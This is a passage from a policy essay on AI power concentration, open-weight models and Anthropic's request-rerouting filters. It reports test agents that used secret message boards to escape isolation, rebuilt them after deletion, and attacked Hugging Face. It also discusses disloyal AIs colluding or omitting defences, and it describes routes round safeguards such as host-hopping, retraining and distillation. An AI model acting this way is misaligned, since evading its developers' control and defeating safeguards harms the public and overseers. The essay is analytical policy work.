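| 30% | 2.3 times as good |
| 50% | No advance is safe |

These limits assume that everyone else's AIs work together and that attack is no easier than defence. If only a third of those AIs cooperated, the developer with 10% of the chips could win with a model just over three times as good. If an attacker also needed only a third of the defenders' strength, any lead in model quality would be enough. Strength may not add up this way, since ten average chess players working together would probably lose to a grandmaster.

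Small advances can also add up in secret. If the same developer repeatedly doubled the quality of its model without sharing it, it would have 80 against 90 after three rounds and 160 against 90 after four, so other people would have to find out before the fourth round.

AI that improves itself could much more quickly break the condition that no one is stronger than everyone else combined. In Meta's essay, Zuckerberg concedes that such a system might find ways to get 100 times as much intelligence from the same electricity. With that gain, a company with only 1% of the chips would have 100 units of capacity against everyone else's 99. Zuckerberg hopes that several companies would reach this point at about the same time, and wants them to devote a large majority of their compute to the public's goals. But if one company used 10% of the world's compute for self-improvement and made a hundredfold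 gain, it would have 1,000 units against 90, so sharing the improvement would matter much more than sharing the chips.

Dickens thinks the scheme would need an international agreement to keep capabilities advancing slowly and make developers comply. Countries would ban self-improving AI and, much as in Plan A, monitor chips and be able to shut down a developer that broke the rules. Even so, Dickens gives his scheme only about a 1% to 10% chance of stopping a developer from keeping its AI to itself, and doubts it would help against terrorists and other attackers who got the AI along with everyone else. One reader suggested using the time between models to predict the most dangerous new capabilities and prepare defences against them.

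### Cyberattacks

Defenders have their best chance in software, because they can repair a flaw once and copy the repair to every machine at almost no cost. Buterin expects that developers will eventually use AI to find every serious flaw before they release a program, or to prove mathematically that critical code is safe. An attacker with the same AI would then find nothing to exploit. He admits that he is more optimistic than most cybersecurity experts, and that some flaws would remain because it is hard to specify exactly what people want a program to do.

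The years before that could be dangerous. Suppose an AI shows a hospital and an attacker the same 100 flaws in the hospital's computers. The hospital has to repair all of them without breaking anything its patients depend on, while the attacker needs only one. Drago and Laine worry most about old code that controls physical infrastructure and belongs to organisations with little technical skill. Zuckerberg's plan to give the government early access would help, but it works by giving defenders better tools than the public has.

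Both sides can cite an incident from the summer of 2026, when an AI agent that OpenAI was supposed to be testing in isolation attacked Hugging Face, a website where people share AI models. According to Platformer's *Superintelligence is a dragon* (2026), agents used secret message boards to coordinate their way out of the test environment, and recreated the boards after OpenAI deleted them. Zuckerberg points out that Hugging Face relied on openly available models to repair its weaknesses. Wide access therefore helped Hugging Face, but only after the attack. The attacker was also an AI that its own developer had failed to control, which is a different danger from a criminal with a powerful tool.

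### Pandemics

Biological defences are slower because someone has to manufacture and install them and persuade people to use them. Zuckerberg argues that people have been able to make harmful compounds for decades but have rarely done so, perhaps because it is less profitable than hacking. He would restrict dangerous materials, speed up the approval of new treatments, and change the strategy if harmful cases began to appear.

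The past is a weak guide to the risk of giving everyone a powerful AI, because few people have had the skill to make a biological weapon and such an AI could give that skill to many more. Waiting for harm before acting is also a poor plan if the first case could be a pandemic. Platformer, whose author discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, objects that Zuckerberg never explains how his approach would handle an irreversible disaster.

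Buterin roughly estimates how much defences could slow an airborne disease. Cleaner air might cut its spread fourfold, instant tests showing people when to quarantine might cut it threefold, and a general boost to the immune system might cut it by a factor of 1.5, for a combined 18-fold cut. A person with measles infects about 12 to 18 others when nobody is immune, so these defences would reduce that to about one or fewer, and outbreaks would tend to die out. Without the tests, the cut would be only sixfold, and each patient would still infect two or three people.

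These factors are guesses, and they assume that nearly every building has the equipment and that infected people stay at home. Buterin adds that they don't cover mirror life, hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image versions of life's molecules.

Buterin was responding to *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others in which an untrustworthy AI kills nearly everyone with biological weapons. In *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, Kokotajlo (2025) agrees that protecting people is better than hunting down attackers where it's possible. But he points out that societies deal with murder by catching murderers, because they could never protect everyone with body armour. In the same discussion, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky doubted that anyone would build the defences in time, since even after Covid-19 governments had not shut down experiments that make viruses more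 dangerous.

Giving everyone an equally good AI would not solve this problem. Buterin's defences rely on air filters and tests, and Drago and Laine would add identity checks on buyers of dangerous biological materials. A country could have all of these whether or not its citizens had superintelligence, but it would need them more urgently as more people gained access to it.

### Coups

Giving everyone a powerful AI protects best against a coup by an AI company, because the company's leaders lose their main advantage if the public has nearly the same model. A president who wants to stay in power illegally has other advantages, including soldiers, police and perhaps armed robots. A citizen's superintelligent AI lawyer might win a case against him but could not make the troops obey the judge.

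Personal agents could still help people notice a plot, see through propaganda and organise resistance. Buterin wants everyone to have an AI that runs on their own device and is loyal to them, so that nobody has to face a highly persuasive AI without help. He also wants local authorities to run their own physical security, with systems that a central power can't hack or take over.

The early access that Zuckerberg proposes for the government would make this harder. If officials always received models before the public, they would stay somewhat ahead, and they would also have more compute. These advantages would help them stop criminals, but would also help a leader stop an opposition movement. Buterin regards military and related organisations as the main source of risk, and expects them to push for exemptions from any treaty on AI hardware.

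### The company behind the agent

A personal agent may still depend on a company that can change it. In *No Zuckerberg, The Future is Not Just For Individuals*, Brandtzaeg (2026) argues that equal access to AI does not give people equal power, because the companies that own the data centres decide which models exist, how they behave and what they cost. He warns that personal agents can create an "illusion of decentralization". Even the extra compute that Zuckerberg wants to auction would go to those who could pay for it.

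Suppose a woman asks her Meta agent to help her campaign against a data centre Meta plans to build near her home. Meta would have the usual powers of an intermediary, and could also make the agent give her slightly worse advice without her knowing. The conflict of interest is realistic, since Platformer reports that Louisiana officials held no public meeting about a Meta data centre before they announced the deal.

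Zuckerberg promises a fully private mode in which even Meta could not see what people told their agents. Axios notes that Meta AI's existing policies let Meta train its systems on nearly every interaction, although Meta had recently added an incognito mode. A private mode would stop Meta from reading the woman's plans, but Meta would still control the model that advised her.

Meta also has a commercial reason to influence what agents recommend. PPC Land's *Zuckerberg's 6,500-word AI letter never mentions advertising once* (2026) counts 23 uses of "balance of power" in Zuckerberg's essay, and puts Meta's advertising revenue at $59.36 billion in one quarter. A free agent that managed people's health, money and shopping would be a very valuable place to advertise. Zuckerberg says the agents would follow their users' goals, but users would find it hard to check whether an advertiser had paid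 for a suggestion.

The Lowy Institute's *No, Mark Zuckerberg, the future is not yet for everyone* recalls that in 2015 Zuckerberg defended subsidised access to Facebook in developing countries as a way to support people's social and economic rights. The company gained new markets, and United Nations investigators later documented its role in spreading hate speech in Myanmar. The article argues that with AI, too, Meta could make its users more capable while making itself more powerful.

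Zuckerberg says neither he nor anyone else should decide alone how to deploy superintelligence. He is giving Meta's independent directors the power to approve safety criteria and to review whether each new model meets them. But he acknowledges that Meta is founder-controlled, and its users don't elect the directors.

People would depend less on Meta if they could run the model themselves. On the day of the essay, Meta released Muse Glimmer, a model that can run on a personal computer. But Zuckerberg has promised to open only "some" models, and a year earlier, in Meta's *Personal Superintelligence*, he wrote that the company would have to be careful about what it released. If the strongest models stayed in Meta's data centres, the woman would have to accept a weaker agent to have one that Meta could not alter.

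Competition would give users another choice of AI. Matt Lane of the digital rights group Fight for the Future supports open-source AI but thinks only Meta would benefit if everyone used Meta's systems (Chan and Ortutay, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*). In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Konwinski proposes a research commons in which scientists from universities and companies would share enough compute to work on frontier models without a private company's permission. He concedes that its budget would be smaller than the largest companies'. The commons could examine those companies' models and develop alternatives, but it probably couldn't counter a company that kept a much better model for itself.

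### What happens if the agents are not loyal

Personal agents can balance one another only if they serve their users. Zuckerberg argues that people won't hand sensitive tasks to agents they distrust, so by the time billions of people are using and scrutinising them, developers will have solved alignment. But people can trust an AI that is deceiving them. Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that wants to pause advanced AI, asked why Meta thought anyone could control something so much more capable than people. Chan and Ortutay note that AI models, including one of Meta's own, had recently hacked other companies at least three times.

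Kokotajlo makes the same objection to Buterin's plan. In *AI 2027*, the leading company never learns how to make an AI loyal to anyone, so nobody has a loyal agent to distribute. Another commenter, Abram Demski, added that the best AIs would be designing the defences, and could leave out any that threatened their own plans. Having more companies might not help, because they would train their models on similar data with similar methods. Lukas Finnveden thought that several disloyal superintelligences might cooperate against people and divide the gains. Someone replied by suggesting that an AI might side with people in return for a larger share, but others doubted that people could enforce such a bargain.

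The fairest reply is Davidson and Hadshar's argument for several AGI projects, which is that a single project could make the same mistake and would have no rival AI to oppose it. In the discussion of Buterin's essay, Davidson argued that a trustworthy AI could be six months behind the leader and still protect people, because both a takeover and the defences against it would take years of physical construction. Kokotajlo thought six months would probably be too long, and would be more optimistic if several companies stayed within three months of the leader.

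The earlier calculation shows why those three months might matter. Suppose one developer had 30% of the chips and models doubled in quality every three months. Multiplying chip share by model quality, a three-month lead would give it 60 against 70 for everyone else combined, and a six-month lead would give it 120 against 70. But if it needed two years to build the factories and weapons for a takeover, its opponents would have time to respond, provided they recognised the danger and its lead did not keep growing.

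Kokotajlo agrees with Buterin that building one dominant AI is not the only way forward, and that hostility to open source has its own risks. He would accept some untrustworthy AIs as long as the most powerful ones were trustworthy, and he wants countries to regulate AI development together to achieve that. Drago and Laine think spreading AI widely would make it harder for a rogue system to take over, unless that system could improve itself very quickly. In that case, they accept that preventing anyone from creating such a system would matter more.

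## Open-weight models, where no intermediary stands in the way

Anyone may download and alter an open-weight AI model. A person who runs one on their own machine doesn't need Meta, or any other company, to keep a promise about privacy.

Once a model's weights are public, its developer loses nearly all the powers of an intermediary. It can't recall the file, since other people hold copies, and it can't cut anyone off. It has no record of what users ask, so it won't notice someone collecting instructions for a weapon piece by piece, and no court or ministry can make it hand over their questions. It can train the model to refuse dangerous requests or supply a filter to run beside it, but users can retrain the model and delete the filter. Some models comply with dangerous requests even without this tampering. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*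 reports that GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, refused none of the cyberattack or dual-use biology tasks set by the non-profit SaferAI.

Most people can't run the largest open models themselves. The file for Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, takes up about 1.56 terabytes. A report by Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, lists a set-up of at least 64 specialised chips for running it, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Many users therefore reach such models through a hosting company, which can record and refuse requests like any other intermediary. But several hosts can offer the same model, so a user refused by one can try another. An attacker can do this too, and needs to find only one careless host. Moonshot's licence sets commercial conditions for large hosts, according to *Kimi K3 weights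 are open (with an asterisk)*, but a criminal with a copy of the file can ignore them.

### How far open models trail closed ones

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) estimates that the best open model is about three months behind the best closed models on sale. He used an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis that scores models from different years on a common scale. For each open model, he looked for when a publicly available closed model first matched or beat its score.

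On 3 December 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open models with a score of 337, which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323, which Claude Fable 5 had reached 177 days earlier. Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, and the lag of the best open model will grow by a day each day until someone publishes a better one.

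Raschka points out that developers may have reached these scores earlier with models they kept private. The public could therefore be further behind the strongest existing models, which matters more if the danger is that a company uses a secret model to seize power.

The gap seems wider in cybersecurity. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, 2026) uses an index that the research group Epoch AI builds from cybersecurity tests. According to *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026), the top open model in October, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, scored 160, between OpenAI's GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). The best closed models had by then reached 171. Mantell and Stewart warn that some of these scores rest on only a few tests.

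It isn't clear whether open models are catching up with closed ones. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, puts the cybersecurity lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. But for general ability, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an average lag of about three months in October 2025, and *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) reports an average of four months since January 2026. The estimated lag also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models* puts it at four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. One possible reason is that developers train their models on material that resembles the public tests.

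### Kimi K3.1 Pro and limits inside the model

Moonshot tried to put a limit where users couldn't simply delete it. The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that the company removed material related to cyberattacks from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro. According to The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model*, Moonshot had found such material in both mid-training, in which a developer feeds a partly trained model more carefully chosen text, and reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and learns from its successes. Moonshot removed the material from both stages but kept general programming.

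The company then tested how well the model could find and exploit software flaws, and compared it with a similar version trained without these measures. The unrestricted version scored 90.5% and Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 81%, so the measures doubled the failure rate. But Kimi K3.1 Pro still did better than the model it replaced, probably because a model that can write and repair complicated programs has already learned much of what it needs to attack them.

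How much protection this gives depends on whether an attacker can try again. Suppose an attack has five steps, a failure at any step exposes the attacker, and the chance of success at each step equals the model's test score. The attack would succeed 61% of the time with the unrestricted model and 35% of the time with the restricted one. But if the attacker can safely retry a step, and the attempts are independent, the restricted model would complete that step within two attempts 96% of the time, more often than the unrestricted model would in one. People who run the model on their own chips can often practise on a copy of the target's software before they attack the target.

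Someone could also retrain a model to put the missing knowledge back. AI Central's *What "Open-Weight AI" Means* describes methods for adapting a general model to a specialised task within hours on one powerful chip, though a model as large as Kimi K3.1 Pro would need far more hardware. Retraining takes more data and skill than deleting a filter, so this kind of limit should hinder beginners more than experts.

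Moonshot alone decided what to remove from its model, and security engineers lose the same capabilities as attackers. A developer could use the same method to leave out political ideas, and TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Unsafe and Unreliable, Finds NIST-Backed Study* reports that American government testers found Chinese political censorship inside DeepSeek's weights. However, Moonshot can't add limits to a copy that someone has already downloaded. That copy has a known weakness, but nobody can later change its rules or quietly send its users' questions to a worse model.

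Moonshot says it aims not to publish weights that would extend "the absolute frontier of cyber capability". That standard rises whenever a competitor releases a better hacking model. If closed models could one day shut down a power grid, Moonshot could publish a model with the same ability and still meet that standard.

### A filter that some people can avoid

In the earlier example, a million people each had a one-in-a-million chance of carrying out a catastrophic attack in a given year. A filter that stopped 99% of attempts cut the yearly risk from 63% to about 1%, but only if everyone had to use the filtered model. Suppose now that 5% of these people can use an equally capable model without a filter. None of their attempts meet any resistance, and 1% of everyone else's attempts get through. The expected number of successful attacks each year is:

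0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0.01 = 0.0595

The chance of at least one is then about 6%. The median time to catastrophe falls from 69 years to about 12.

More generally, let u be the share of people who can avoid the filter and f the share of attempts that the filter stops. The chance of at least one catastrophe in a year is:

1 − (1 − p)^(nu) × (1 − p(1 − f))^(n(1 − u))

The first factor after the minus sign is the chance that nobody with an unfiltered model succeeds, and the second is the chance that nobody succeeds through the filter.

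| Attempts the filter stops | People who can avoid it | Yearly risk |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | None | 1.0% |
| 99% | 1% | 2.0% |
| 99% | 5% | 5.8% |
| 99.9% | 5% | 5.0% |
| 100% | 5% | 4.9% |
| 99% | 50% | 40% |

If 5% of people can avoid the filter, even a perfect filter leaves a risk of 4.9%. Engineers could spend years cutting the filter's failures tenfold and lower the risk by less than one percentage point. If only 1% of people could avoid the filter, the risk would fall far more.

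Risky Business News' *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* argues that advances in open models make it pointless to debate limits on closed ones. In this calculation, that is true only if most dangerous people can switch to open models. If 5% can, the filter still cuts the risk from 63% to 6%. If half can, the risk falls only to 40%, and the filter's false positives become much harder to justify.

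Nobody knows what share of dangerous people would switch to open models, and that share can change. People whose requests keep being refused have a reason to learn to use an open model, and hosting companies spare them the cost of buying chips. Those who switch may also be the most capable, so 5% of dangerous people could account for much more than 5% of the danger.

### What a few months' delay is worth

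The 6% figure assumes that the open model is as capable as the closed one. If closed models become able to help with a particular catastrophic attack on 1 January and open models catch up six months later, the risk over that first year is about 3.4%, compared with 4.6% for a three-month lag and 5.8% for no lag. From the second year the risk is 5.8% a year in every case, so over ten years a six-month lag lowers the total risk only from about 45% to 43%.

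The delay is worth much more if people use it to prepare. If six months of work made nine out of ten later attempts fail, the yearly risk after open models caught up would be about 0.6%. Programmers can fix a lot of software in six months, but fitting air filters in most of the world's buildings would take much longer, so the same delay gives less protection against a pandemic.

A constant lag can also give defenders a lasting advantage in direct competition with attackers. Lyptus Research measured the length of hacking tasks, by how long a human would need, that models can complete in half of their attempts. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that this length has doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, and that open models trail closed ones by the same amount of time. If both figures held, the best closed models would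 always manage tasks about twice as long as the best open ones. A bank with a closed model might then keep finding flaws in its systems before attackers with an open model find them.

The bank would need a provider willing to help it. When Hugging Face came under attack in the summer of 2026, it first asked closed frontier models for help, but their safeguards blocked the requests. It then used an open GLM model from Z.ai, according to @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*, which summarises an analysis by the research firm RedMonk. In that case, the defender couldn't use the better model because a filter failed to distinguish it from an attacker.

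Open models are already good enough for some attacks. Mozilla publishes the code for Firefox security fixes before users receive the update, so anyone can study a fix to find the flaw. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026) used GLM-5.3 to do this, and it produced working attacks on six Firefox releases for about $1,000 each. This was a test, and Mozilla could make such attacks harder by shortening the wait between publishing a fix and delivering it. But delays in the arrival of more capable open models would not protect Firefox users from this method, because GLM-5.3 can already use it.

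### Learning from a closed model's answers

Developers can use closed models to build open ones through distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. A developer can open accounts with the stronger model's provider, send an enormous number of questions, and train on the replies. Even if the provider keeps its weights secret, a competitor can copy many of the model's abilities from the replies it sells.

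Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, has accused Moonshot of doing this with Anthropic's models. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that government tests of Kimi K3 support the accusation, because the model did much worse at hacking than leading American models. If closed models refuse to write attacks, a model trained on their answers will have few examples to learn from. But Kimi K3 could also be weak at hacking because Moonshot trained it less on such tasks, so the tests are only slight evidence.

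Interconnects' *Kimi K3 the open weights escalation* argues that distillation explains at most a small part of Kimi K3's strength, and that Chinese companies are very good at building models. The dispute matters because the leading companies' remaining control depends partly on how much open developers rely on distillation. If they rely on it heavily, they can't catch up with a model until its owner sells access to it, and a slowdown among closed developers would slow them too. If they rely on it only a little, withholding a model from the public would deny it to millions of users without delaying its open competitors for long.

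Preventing distillation also reduces users' privacy, because a provider has to keep logs to look for suspicious patterns across many accounts, and may have to check who its customers are. The law offers providers little help. @IT notes that they complain about breaches of their terms of service rather than of copyright, because it is unclear how copyright applies to models. A developer in another country can often just open a new account when one is closed.

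### Training spread over many sites

Chips are easiest to control when a frontier model has to be trained in one enormous data centre. In ordinary training, thousands of chips exchange results after every small adjustment to the weights, so developers keep them close together and link them with very fast connections. DiLoCo, a method that Google DeepMind researchers published in 2023, reduces this traffic by having each group of chips train its own copy of the model for hundreds of steps before the groups combine their changes. In the researchers' experiment, eight groups did as well as ordinary training while communicating 500 times less.

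Prime Intellect used a version of this method in 2024 to train INTELLECT-1 on machines on three continents. The model had 10 billion weights, and Kimi K3 has 280 times as many. Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1 on about a trillion tokens, which took about 6 × 10^22 operations by the usual rule of six operations per weight per token. That is about 1/17,000 of the 10^27 limit in MacAskill's draft treaty. Spread-out training therefore did not threaten such a limit in 2024, though developers may have closed part of the gap since.

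For a secret project, more sites also mean more chances of discovery. If inspectors have a 10% chance of finding each site, independently, there is a 35% chance that ten sites all stay hidden and about a 0.003% chance that a hundred do. Splitting into smaller sites helps the project hide only if those sites are much harder to find. With a hundred sites, the chance of finding each one would have to fall to about 0.7% for the project to have an even chance of staying hidden.

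A country can also escape foreign control of chips by making its own. According to AI Central, the Chinese developer of GLM-5 trained it entirely on Huawei chips. A training limit that covered only NVIDIA's customers would not apply to such a project, which is one reason Plan A needs China's agreement.

### Misuse, privacy and independence

Britain's AI Security Institute has warned that open models' growing hacking skills pose "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse", The Decoder reports. The Firefox experiment and the SaferAI tests support this warning, but they measure what a model can do, not how often criminals use it. Investigators may struggle to find out how often they do, because a model running on an attacker's own machine leaves no record with a provider. Finding few proven cases would therefore be weak evidence that open models are safe. But a rise in attacks wouldn't show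 that open models were to blame, since attackers can also use closed ones.

@IT reports the argument that making a biological or nuclear weapon involves much greater practical obstacles than attacking software. This is a good reason to expect hacking to come first, but future models still warrant concern because nobody could withdraw an open model that turned out to remove most of those obstacles.

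The gains in freedom are easier to observe. A hospital that runs a model on its own machines can keep its patients' records there, and a dissident who does the same can ask a question without leaving a log for the police to seize. Business Standard's *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle* adds that whoever runs the model becomes responsible for security, updates and legal compliance. A hospital with careless staff might therefore protect its patients better by using a well-run provider.

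People with their own copy of a model also don't have to worry about what its provider decides next. When Anthropic retired two Claude models, according to AI Central, every application that relied on them had to switch models or stop working. Pedhapati, Jaiswal and Maini, in *Open-Weight Models Are Catching Up*, explain why their security company tests open models. They fear that a government will restrict exports of a closed model, or that its developer will add hidden safeguards that make it worse at their work. They would rather a model refused outright, because then they would know that they need another one.

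Independence from American companies often means using Chinese models. @IT cites an estimate that Chinese models rose from 4.5% of companies' use on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, in early 2025 to 63% in the first week of July 2026. A German manufacturer that runs Kimi K3 on its own chips depends on the model's developer, Moonshot, for improvements, but neither Moonshot nor the Chinese government can take away the version it has. An American provider could cut off a closed model overnight, by its own choice or on a government's orders.

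The manufacturer might still never get a better open model. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* reports that publishing weights helps Chinese developers spread their models when they have too few chips to serve every user themselves. If they get more chips, they will have less reason to publish. Meta published the weights of its Llama models but then did not publish those of Muse Spark.

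Open weights also give outsiders more freedom to study models. Because the American testers ran DeepSeek's models on their own machines, they could tell that the censorship was in the weights and not in a filter on DeepSeek's website. Independent researchers could look for secret loyalties in the same way, though usually without knowing how the developer had trained the model. According to Tom's Hardware, Mozilla counted 16 notable open releases, and none disclosed enough about its training data to meet the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI.

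### The July 2026 letter

The argument over restrictions became urgent after Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026. Less than a week later, the White House stepped up its accusations of distillation and hinted that it might impose sanctions or ban American companies from using Chinese models. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of NVIDIA, then posted an open letter against restrictions on open models. The signatories included Microsoft, IBM, Dell, Hugging Face, the Linux Foundation and the French developer Mistral. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI did not sign at first, but Google and OpenAI joined the next day. By the end of the week 235 companies had signed, according to @IT.

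Many of the companies on both sides had money at stake. NVIDIA sells chips to people who run open models, and IBM sells consulting and software for its own open models. Anthropic, which has consistently argued that open models lack safeguards against cyberattacks and biological misuse, sells access to closed models that compete with them. The number of signatures is therefore a poor guide to the public interest, though having money at stake doesn't make any of the companies' arguments wrong.

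A ban on using Chinese models would mostly affect people who obey the law. An American hospital would have to delete its copy, while a criminal could keep one. In the calculation above, the ban would hardly reduce the 5% of dangerous people who can avoid the filter, but it would take a private and independent model away from everyone else.

A rule about publishing new weights could do more, because the developer can still change its plans before release. Moonshot released Kimi K3 as an online service on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. British and American government testers assessed the model's hacking skills before that date (UK AISI and CAISI, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). Neither government could have ordered Moonshot to wait if the results had been alarming.

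The Indian Express reports that in October 2026 the Chinese government proposed banning exports of AI technology that generates malware and restricting exports of tools that use AI to find software flaws. If it applied such rules to model weights, officials in Beijing would decide which of the world's best open models people in other countries could download.

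## Claude Fable 5, a model that filters and reroutes requests

Claude Fable 5 is the clearest existing example of an AI model behind an intermediary that filters and routes requests. Anthropic keeps the weights secret and every request passes through its filters, so it can change the rules for using the model at any time. Moonshot can't do this for a copy of Kimi K3.1 Pro that someone has already downloaded.

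Anthropic released Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both are the same underlying model. Anyone could use Fable 5, but filters sent requests on certain subjects to a weaker model. Anthropic removed some of those filters from Mythos 5 and offered it only to a small group of vetted organisations that defend computer networks or provide infrastructure. The company had kept its previous model of this class from the public since April. The filters let Anthropic sell most of the new model's abilities to everyone while holding back the most dangerous ones.

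In the system card, which describes the model's tests and safeguards, Anthropic wrote that an unfiltered Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers with chemical or biological weapons. Fable 5 with its filters is about as good at hacking as Claude Opus 4.8, the weaker model that took over flagged requests at launch.

### What happens to a flagged request

Suppose a pharmacology student asks Fable 5 how snake venom lowers blood pressure. Her question is harmless, and research on it led to captopril, a common blood pressure medicine. But someone who wanted to make a poison might ask the same question.

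Smaller AI systems called classifiers check the student's request and the model's reply as it is written. They look for content about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, and for attempts at distillation. If a classifier flags her question, Opus 4.8 answers it instead of Fable 5, and she sees a notice about the switch. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Opus 4.8 can't reason well enough to complete the high-risk tasks, so Anthropic can let it answer instead of having to refuse.

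The student may still get a good explanation. A chemist designing a new drug would lose more, because Fable 5's lead over other Claude models is largest on long and complex tasks.

The filters catch many harmless questions by design. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company sets them to block requests that are probably harmless but have a small chance of being dangerous. This "safety margin" makes it less likely that a dangerous request gets through. Anthropic made the margin much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, and at launch the filters diverted nearly all biology questions. Building a more precise filter would have delayed the release by weeks or months. The student's question therefore went to the weaker model because of Anthropic's decision about how much harmless use to give up, even if the classifier made no mistake about its content.

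### How often the filters step in

At launch, Anthropic said that the filters triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. A session can contain many requests. If sessions averaged 20 requests and the filters flagged just one request in 5% of sessions, they would flag 0.25% of all requests.

The average can also be low even when a few people trigger the filter very often. If biologists accounted for 4% of sessions and triggered the filter in every one, while other users triggered it in 1% of theirs, the average would be just under 5%, but the biologists could hardly use the model for their work.

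Anthropic has changed the filters several times since June, and its figures count different things.

| Change | Published figure | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|
| Launch, 9 June 2026 | Under 5% | Sessions in which a filter triggered |
| New cybersecurity filter, 1 July | Over 99% | Attempts to use one reported way around the filter that it now blocks |
| New biology filter, 7 August | About 85% fewer | Switches to a weaker model after biology questions |
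| Release of Fable 5.1 | About 60% fewer | Cybersecurity interventions per session in Claude Code, a programming tool |

Anthropic describes the 85% cut in two ways. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), which announced the change, reports a fall in all biology-related switches during the company's testing. *Made with Fable 5.1* reports a fall in how often the filter flags harmless questions about elementary biology and medicine. Both could be about right if elementary questions caused nearly all the biology-related switches. The August wording is the better guide because it comes from the announcement of the change and says where the company measured the fall. The effect on total switches depends on how many of them biology caused. If it caused half, an 85% cut would have reduced the total by about 42.5%.

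The new filter helps patients and students more than scientists. Fable 5 can now interpret a blood test or explain a symptom, but questions on virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to a weaker model. Rerouted biology questions now go to Opus 5, which is newer than the model that handles rerouted cybersecurity requests.

Anthropic also gives two versions of the 60% figure. It says that the filters on Fable 5.1 produce 60% fewer false positives, and elsewhere that Claude Code users can expect about 60% fewer interventions per session. The second is more exact, but it includes requests that the filter was right to flag. Part of the fall came from a change in the rules. Anthropic now lets the model search for flaws in software, which the June filters blocked as ambiguous. A request that was forbidden in June could therefore be allowed with Fable 5.1, although it was no less dangerous.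 The starting point for the comparison was probably also higher than the rate at launch, because the July filter flagged more harmless programming requests.

It is harder to know how many dangerous requests get through. Anthropic reports that before launch, outsiders spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a general way to defeat the filters and found none, though Britain's AI Security Institute made some progress towards one. Those results are encouraging, but they don't rule out a method that nobody has reported.

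### One hundred dangerous requests among 100 million

None of Anthropic's figures gives the share of harmless requests that the filters flag, and that share matters enormously when dangerous requests are rare. Suppose that people send 100 million requests, of which 100 are dangerous. A filter detects 99% of the dangerous ones and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones:

Dangerous requests stopped: 100 × 0.99 = 99

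Harmless requests diverted: 99,999,900 × 0.001 ≈ 100,000

The filter is right 99.9% of the time, but only about one in a thousand of the requests it flags is dangerous. If a company closed the account of everyone it flagged, or reported them to the police, nearly everyone it punished would be innocent. Sending flagged requests to a weaker model does much less harm when the filter is wrong.

| Dangerous requests detected | Harmless requests flagged | Dangerous requests missed | Harmless requests diverted |
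|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.01% | 10 | 10,000 |
| 99% | 0.01% | 1 | 10,000 |
| 99% | 0.1% | 1 | 100,000 |
| 99.9% | 0.3% | 0.1 | 300,000 |

A wider safety margin moves the filter from the third row to the fourth. The company diverts another 200,000 harmless requests and stops an average of 0.9 more dangerous ones, which is about 220,000 diversions for each extra dangerous request stopped. If each diversion wastes a dollar's worth of someone's time, stopping one more dangerous request costs about $220,000. That is worth paying if the request would have led to a pandemic, but not if it would have led to the theft of one password. These numbers are invented, but on this reasoning a wide margin seems much easier to justify for pathogens than for ordinary hacking.

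### The safeguard that users could not see

Anthropic at first gave users no notice when it weakened Fable 5's answers on one subject, frontier AI development (for example, building the systems that train large models). It could do this by altering a user's request before the model received it. Anthropic disclosed this safeguard in the 319-page system card and estimated that it would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. The software developer Willison (2026) quotes the disclosure and the estimate in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*.

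Those small percentages could mean a lot to the organisations concerned. If these organisations used Fable 5 as much as the average customer and accounted for all the affected traffic, at least 30% of their requests would get a weakened answer. The share would be smaller if they used it more than average, as AI developers may well do.

Anthropic justified the restriction by saying that recent models could speed up their own development and that its terms of service already prohibited customers from using Claude to build competing models. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports the objections that followed within hours. Nathan Lambert, who researches open models, called it "appalling" to lose access to his tools in an underhand way. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, thought the policy strengthened the argument that AI companies exaggerate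 safety risks to justify monopolies. Jeremy Howard, who leads the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic would still use its best model for frontier research while sabotaging others who tried to do the same, so AI would keep advancing and power would become more unequal.

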